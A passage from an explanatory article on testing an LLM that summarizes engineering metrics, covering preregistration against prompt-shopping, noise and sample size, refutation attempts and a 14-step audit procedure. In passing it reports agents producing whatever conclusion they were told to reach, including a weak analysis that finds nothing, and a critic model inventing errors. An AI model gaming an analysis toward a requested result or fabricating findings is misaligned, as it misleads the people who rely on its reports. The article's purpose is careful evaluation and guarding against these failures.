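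The engineer should also settle the prompts and scoring rules before seeing any results. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed.

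Writing down a plan gives little protection if the engineer has already tried many prompts on the same data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a plan and then running it on the next suitable model released. In two tasks with no real effect, this would have blocked 73.9% and 72.7% of the false results. An engineer testing a particular reader can't switch models, but can do something similar by fixing the plan today and running it on next month's metrics.

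### How many readings?

Results vary because some weeks are easier to describe than others, and because the reader writes something different each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of noise. Repeating a test on the same cases reduces only the noise between runs. For n weeks with k readings each:

standard error = √((variance between weeks + variance between repeated readings / k) / n)

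Suppose the support gap has a standard deviation of 10 points between weeks and 15 points between readings of the same week.

| Design | Total readings | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, one reading each | 12 | 5.2 points |
| 12 weeks, five readings each | 60 | 3.5 points |
| 60 weeks, one reading each | 60 | 2.3 points |

More repeats on the same 12 weeks could never bring the error below 2.9 points, so new weeks are better when available. Repeats are still worthwhile when suitable data are scarce, as with serious incidents. In one of Wang's examples, a test with 164 questions could detect only differences of at least 11 points between two models. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowered that minimum to 2–4 points. The engineer should likewise calculate the gap for each week before averaging, and should not treat the 20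 claims in one reading as 20 independent results.

### Reporting attempts at refutation

A reading can pass all these checks and still favour the wrong explanation. Fa and Culjak propose that any analysis produced with an AI agent should include the best attempt to refute its main claim. The agent that wrote the analysis could also list rival explanations and run the checks most likely to disprove its conclusion. Publishers could require code that reviewers can run and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main result.

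To show why this is necessary, they gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded. The first reported that symptoms were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for each additional 10 units of vitamin D (interval −0.068 to −0.023), and the second found almost no difference, at +0.005 points per 10 units (−0.050 to +0.060).

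The demonstration is weaker than it looks. The second interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the results don't really conflict. The prompts also told the first agent to use the survey's weights and the second to ignore them. But the second agent does illustrate a risk in the proposal, that an agent told to refute a claim may choose a weak analysis that finds nothing. Failing to find an effect should count against a claim only if the analysis could have detected the effect.

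The usual objection to such a standard is the effort it requires. Fa and Culjak accept that serious attempts at refutation used to take too much time, but argue that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce the refutations just as easily. They point to POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis while limiting false positives. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time.

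This answers the objection only in part, because people still have to judge the refutations. Crayton's third audit required 2,400 ratings. A critic can save work, but it can also add to it, as Gemini did by inventing errors. It therefore makes sense to focus the checking on claims that somebody would act on, such as the one about the 11:40 deployment.

POPPER also reanalyses only existing data, and Fa and Culjak argue that an agent's conclusions remain hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. Engineers can often run such experiments more easily than epidemiologists can. For example, they can undo a deployment on one server, leave it in place on another, and see whether memory use still climbs on both.

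### A procedure

1. Write down the prompts, the rules for calling a claim supported, the smallest support gap that would make the readings useful, and how far the critic's gap may differ from a person's. Do this before collecting the test data.
2. Choose at least 20 periods of new data, including quiet ones. Pair each with a similar period that differs in the feature you want the reader to describe.
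3. Remove dates, host names and filenames, export every table in the same way, and give each a random code.
4. Run the reader on a few tables of random numbers and once with no table. If it tells its usual story, stop and fix the reader or its prompt.
5. Get a reading of each period in a separate session. Split the readings into numbered claims.
6. Mix in at least 100 planted and 100 verified claims, with more verified ones if the reader is good. Have someone confirm which table supports each of them.
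7. Have the critic check every claim against both tables in its pair, in random order and without knowing where the claim came from. Use a program for arithmetic and for tracing numbers.
8. Run the critic again without any table. If it still calls claims about the service supported, replace it or change its instructions.
9. Calculate recall and false-alarm rates separately for a reading's own data and for swapped data. Don't apply a single correction to both if the rates differ.
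10. Ask a person who doesn't know the source of the claims to check about 100 of them against both tables. If the person's support gap differs from the critic's by more than the limit you set in step 1, don't use the critic's gap.
11. Average the gaps across pairs and calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole pairs. A permutation test can provide a p-value.
12. If the gap is too small, stop using the reader for this kind of data. If the gap is large but many claims are unsupported, keep the reader and have someone check or delete the flagged claims.
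13. For each claim that someone may act on, give an agent a fixed budget to refute it. Report every attempt, including those that failed.
14. Publish all four support rates, the critic's error rates and the prompts. Repeat the test whenever the reader, the critic or a prompt changes.
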